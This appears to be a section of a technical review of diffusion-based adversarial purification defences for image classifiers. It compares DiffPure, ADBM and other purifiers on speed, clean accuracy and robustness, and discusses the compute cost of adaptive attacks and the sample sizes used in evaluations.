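Purification also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. In the tests for *ADBM*, a WideResNet-70-16 classified 97.0% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly without purification and 92.5% with DiffPure. Under a white-box attack, DiffPure raised accuracy from 0% to 42.2%. If all errors are equally bad, losing 4.5 points on ordinary images to gain 42.2 on attacked ones is worthwhile only when more than about 10% of incoming images are attacks. An operator who considers a successful attack much worse than an ordinary mistake would accept the loss at a much lower attack rate.

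### Why guided purifiers are slower

Dai and colleagues timed several purifiers, with these results in seconds per image:

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 0.6 | 13.3 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 1.8 | 32.4 |
| Guided purification (GDMP) | 2.2 | 62.8 |
| MimicDiffusion | 2.6 | 146.1 |
| Dai and colleagues' defence | 0.07 | about 1.1 |

The two guided purifiers, GDMP and MimicDiffusion, need extra computation at every denoising step. In MimicDiffusion, the guidance is the gradient of the distance between the input and the network's current estimate of the finished image. Computing that gradient requires a backward pass through the network, which usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so guidance roughly triples the time per step. MimicDiffusion also starts from pure noise, so it has to run the whole denoising process instead of only the last part.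 Despite the extra computation, it did worse than DiffPure once an attack included the guidance gradients.

Dai and colleagues' blur-and-restore defence needs no guidance, because its network receives the blurred image as an extra input at each of 15 steps. They report an average speed-up of 44 times over other diffusion purifiers, but that average includes the slow guided ones. Compared with DiffPure alone, it was about 12 times faster on ImageNet and 9 times faster on CIFAR-10. The speed depends on the super-resolution model. With an older one, SR3, each photograph took 25.1 seconds, almost twice as long as with DiffPure.

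Timings from different laboratories are not comparable, even for the same purifier. DiffPure took 10.56 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture on Nie and colleagues' V100 and 4.42 seconds on an RTX 3090 in the *ADBM* tests. Dai and colleagues measured 0.6 seconds with two RTX 3090s. A second card can at most halve the time. The rest of the difference may come from batching, since the *ADBM* tests processed one picture at a time, which leaves most of a graphics processor idle when the picture is tiny. Counting passes through the network avoids this problem, although a pass through a large network takes more computation than a pass through a small one.

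### Fewer, larger steps

DiffPure's random solver can't simply take larger steps. Each step adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of √(βΔ), where Δ is the step length, and this formula is accurate only when Δ is small. A single step from t* = 0.1 to 0 would add noise of about 0.46, more than the 0.32 that the purifier used to mask the attack.

A deterministic method called DDIM avoids this. The network estimates the noise ẑ in the noisy image, and the method solves the noising equation for the clean image:

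x̂ = (x(t*) − √(1 − α) · ẑ) / √α

A one-step purifier stops there. With more steps, the method mixes x̂ and ẑ again at a lower noise level, makes a new estimate, and repeats this until no noise is left. The only randomness comes from the noise added at the start.

*ADBM* compares the two methods on CIFAR-10, using exact gradients and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy in per cent. The study reports no robust accuracy for one or two random steps, where clean accuracy had already collapsed.

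| Steps | Clean, random | Clean, deterministic | Robust, random | Robust, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.58 | 91.80 | – | 41.41 |
| 2 | 29.10 | 91.79 | – | 41.02 |
| 5 | 68.75 | 92.38 | 31.25 | 42.16 |
| 10 | 84.77 | 92.18 | 41.02 | 41.02 |
| 100 | 90.49 | 93.50 | 45.83 | 41.21 |

Replacing 100 random steps with one deterministic step raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. On the RTX 3090, time per picture fell from 4.42 to 0.060 seconds. Judging from the timings for other step counts, the classifier and other fixed overhead took roughly 0.016 of those 0.060 seconds, so classification with one-step purification took only about four times as long as without it.

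The Gaussian example may explain some of the lost robustness. A single deterministic step keeps the same fraction k of the attacker's change as the random process keeps on average, but with less random variation. For a fine pattern with s = 0.01, the standard deviation between runs falls from about 0.1 to 0.03, so what remains of the attack is less well hidden. For a broad colour change, k is close to 1 with either method, so the number of steps should make little difference to whether a blue bus stays blue.

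Earlier work found that purification tolerates large steps better than image generation does. In *Purify++*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) reduced the number of random steps from 100 to 25, and robust accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 88.0%. When the same solver generated images from scratch, the FID, an image-quality score for which lower is better, worsened from 4.2 to 22.4. They suggest that a purifier makes smaller numerical errors because it starts from a lightly noised image. DiffPure typically scores near 89% under transferred attacks, so this result is better evidence that the images stay recognizable than that the defence would withstand an adaptive attacker.

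### Training a purifier to remove attacks

*ADBM* itself is a diffusion model retrained for purification. Training starts from an existing model and repeats these steps:

1. Take a clean image, and choose a noise level and a random draw of noise.
2. Find a perturbation of up to 8/255 that makes the classifier err on the denoised image, using three steps of PGD with the noise held fixed.
3. Add the perturbation to the noisy image, at full strength for the highest noise level and at less and less strength as the noise level falls to zero.
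4. Train the network to predict the noise plus a scaled copy of the perturbation, so that subtracting its output removes both.

The classifier doesn't change during this training. Retraining takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of what the original model needed. Holding the noise fixed in step 2 avoids averaging over many runs. When the researchers let the noise vary, or left the classifier out of step 2, most of the improvement disappeared.

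The next table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The adversarially trained classifier was attacked with AutoAttack, and the purifiers were attacked with PGD+EOT, which is stronger against randomised defences.

| Defence | Unattacked | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
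| DiffPure, 5 steps | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| DiffPure, 1 step | 92.3 | 43.0 | 45.2 | 59.6 |
| ADBM, 5 steps | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| ADBM, 1 step | 91.5 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 61.9 |

ADBM improved on DiffPure by 3 to 6 points in most of these tests, including those with L1 and L2 attacks, which it was not trained on. Adversarial training was still far better than ADBM against the L-infinity attack used in its training, but far worse against the L1 and L2 attacks.

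The same study also tests a colour attack, Natural Color Fool, classed there as "patch-like". On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with five denoising steps, accuracy under this attack was 30.1% for DiffPure and 33.9% for ADBM. On unattacked photographs it was 77.3% and 79.5%, so more than half of ADBM's lead was already there without the attack. Learning to remove faint patterns apparently helped little against colour changes. Both purifiers still did much better than an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which scored 3.8%. Under the latent attack, DiffPure scored 39.8% and ADBM 42.8%.

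These were transferred attacks, so the figures are upper bounds on robustness, and they are already low. Zhao and colleagues found DiffPure much stronger, with Natural Color Fool succeeding on only 36.5% of photographs. The small number of steps probably doesn't explain the gap, since it made almost no difference under L-infinity attacks. The choice of networks may explain more, but Zhao and colleagues don't state which ones they used.

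### Other ways to purify quickly

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) describes a one-step purifier called OSCP. An encoder compresses the image into a latent, one network call purifies the latent, and a decoder turns it back into an image. Like ADBM, OSCP uses a classifier during training, so its training, unlike DiffPure's, is not independent of attacks.

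Another option is to purify images without diffusion. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used learned compression models, which discard some detail and then fill in plausible detail when they decompress the image. One of these, CRDR, processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds on an RTX 3090. Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier took over an hour, or more than 36 seconds per image, which is close to Dai and colleagues' 32.4 seconds.

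Räber and colleagues call CRDR and Lee and Kim's purifier comparably robust, with accuracies of 35.9% and 42.2% at 4/255. But the CRDR figure comes from an attack of only ten iterations, and its accuracy fell to 19.2% with 400. They also attacked a shortened version of Lee and Kim's purifier at 8/255 for 100 iterations and estimated its accuracy at 19.9%, compared with 8.9% for CRDR under an attack of the same length. CRDR therefore seems to save much of its time by giving up robustness.

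### Voting and higher noise levels

A vote protects against an unlucky draw of noise but multiplies the computation by the number of purifications. At 17.14 seconds each, 128 purifications of one ImageNet photograph would take 37 minutes on a V100 if run one after another. Batching them shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of network passes. Carlini and colleagues' certificates require 10,000 single-pass purifications per photograph, as many passes as 67 runs of DiffPure at t* = 0.15.

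One-step purifiers greatly reduce the compute needed for voting. A vote over 128 one-step purifications takes 128 passes, compared with 100 for a single run of the original DiffPure on CIFAR-10. It is unclear whether voting would help as much, because the gains that Kassis and colleagues measured came from the full random process, which varies more between runs than one-step purification does.

Larger changes can require a higher t*, which increases running time further if the step length stays the same. At V100 speeds, the 400 or 500 steps that Nie and colleagues used on face images would take roughly 45 to 56 seconds. A deterministic solver can cover the longer distance in the same number of steps, but clean accuracy still falls. With five deterministic steps on CIFAR-10, raising the noise level from 0.1 to 0.15 increased DiffPure's robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but reduced its clean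 accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on which attribute the classifier detects. When t* rose from 0.4 to 0.5, clean accuracy hardly changed for eyeglasses, from 93.9% to 93.8%, but fell from 89.8% to 87.6% for smiles. The extra noise would probably do almost nothing against a recoloured bus, since broad colour survives it.

### The price of an adaptive attack

The attack behind the *ADBM* figures ran for 200 iterations and averaged 20 purifications in each. Against the original DiffPure, with 100 steps per purification, this comes to

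200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000

network passes for a single image, before counting the work of computing gradients. Checkpointing runs every step forwards a second time and then backwards, so the true cost is probably about four times as high. At 4.42 seconds per purification, the first forward passes alone would take almost five hours per picture, though batching would reduce this considerably.

The researchers checked whether their attack used enough compute. Doubling the number of purifications per iteration left DiffPure's accuracy at 45.6%, and doubling the number of iterations left it at 46.2%, compared with 45.8% for the standard attack. Against a five-step purifier, the standard attack needs 20,000 passes per image, which they describe as comparable to AutoAttack's compute.

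Räber and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU hours on an attack against Lee and Kim's purifier that failed to lower accuracy. They trained a stand-in network to imitate the purifier and took gradients from the stand-in. Creating the training pairs was especially compute-intensive. On 100 images, with perturbations limited to 8/255, accuracy was 68% without the attack and 69% with it. They think the stand-in failed to capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run.

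Their second attempt used real gradients and far less computation. They shortened the purifier to nine steps to differentiate through all of it, and attacked 64 images that it had classified correctly. The attack took two days on two A100 GPUs, or 1.5 GPU hours per image. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack, and by the end only 14.1% of the images had never been misclassified. Multiplying the 28.1% by the purifier's clean accuracy gives the 19.9% in their comparison with CRDR. At the same speed, one A100 would need more than eight years to attack all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

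### How many images are enough

Because of these costs, most evaluations use a few hundred images. If a defence classifies a share p of n images correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 256 images and a result near 50%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points in each direction. Halving the error takes four times as many images. The table gives the resulting number of network passes, in millions, for the 200-iteration attack.

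| Images | Standard error at 50% | Passes, 100-step purifier | Passes, one-step purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.3 points | 26 | 0.3 |
| 256 | 3.1 points | 102 | 1 |
| 512 | 2.2 points | 205 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 4,000 | 40 |

Attacking a one-step purifier on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take fewer than half as many passes as attacking the original DiffPure on 256 images.

Small samples are a particular problem when researchers compare defences. For two separate samples of 512 images, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, so a 5-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Testing both defences on the same images helps, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose the new defence alone is right on 60 of 512 images and the old one alone is right on 30. The improvement is 5.9 points, with a standard error of 1.8.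 Papers rarely report these two counts, although collecting them requires no extra testing.

The choice of images can shift a result too. Nie and colleagues tested 11 adversarially trained classifiers on their 512 CIFAR-10 images and compared the accuracies under L-infinity attacks with published ones for the full test set. They describe most of the gaps as small, but ten of the 11 classifiers scored higher on the subset, and the average difference across all 11 was 1.2 points in the subset's favor, so the subset was probably a little easier.

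These calculations don't account for a weak attack. Nie and colleagues reported DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an error margin of only 0.39 points, but attacks with better gradients later lowered that accuracy by more than 20 points. It makes sense to use computation first to get the attack to converge, and only then to test more images.

Fast purification could make a thorough test of colour attacks practical. The search over hue and saturation needs 3,600 purifications per image. With a one-step purifier that takes 0.060 seconds a run, that would be 216 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture, or about 31 hours for 512 pictures on a single RTX 3090. Colour attacks that need gradients have fewer settings to adjust than there are pixels, but this would save very little computation, because most of it is in the purifier.
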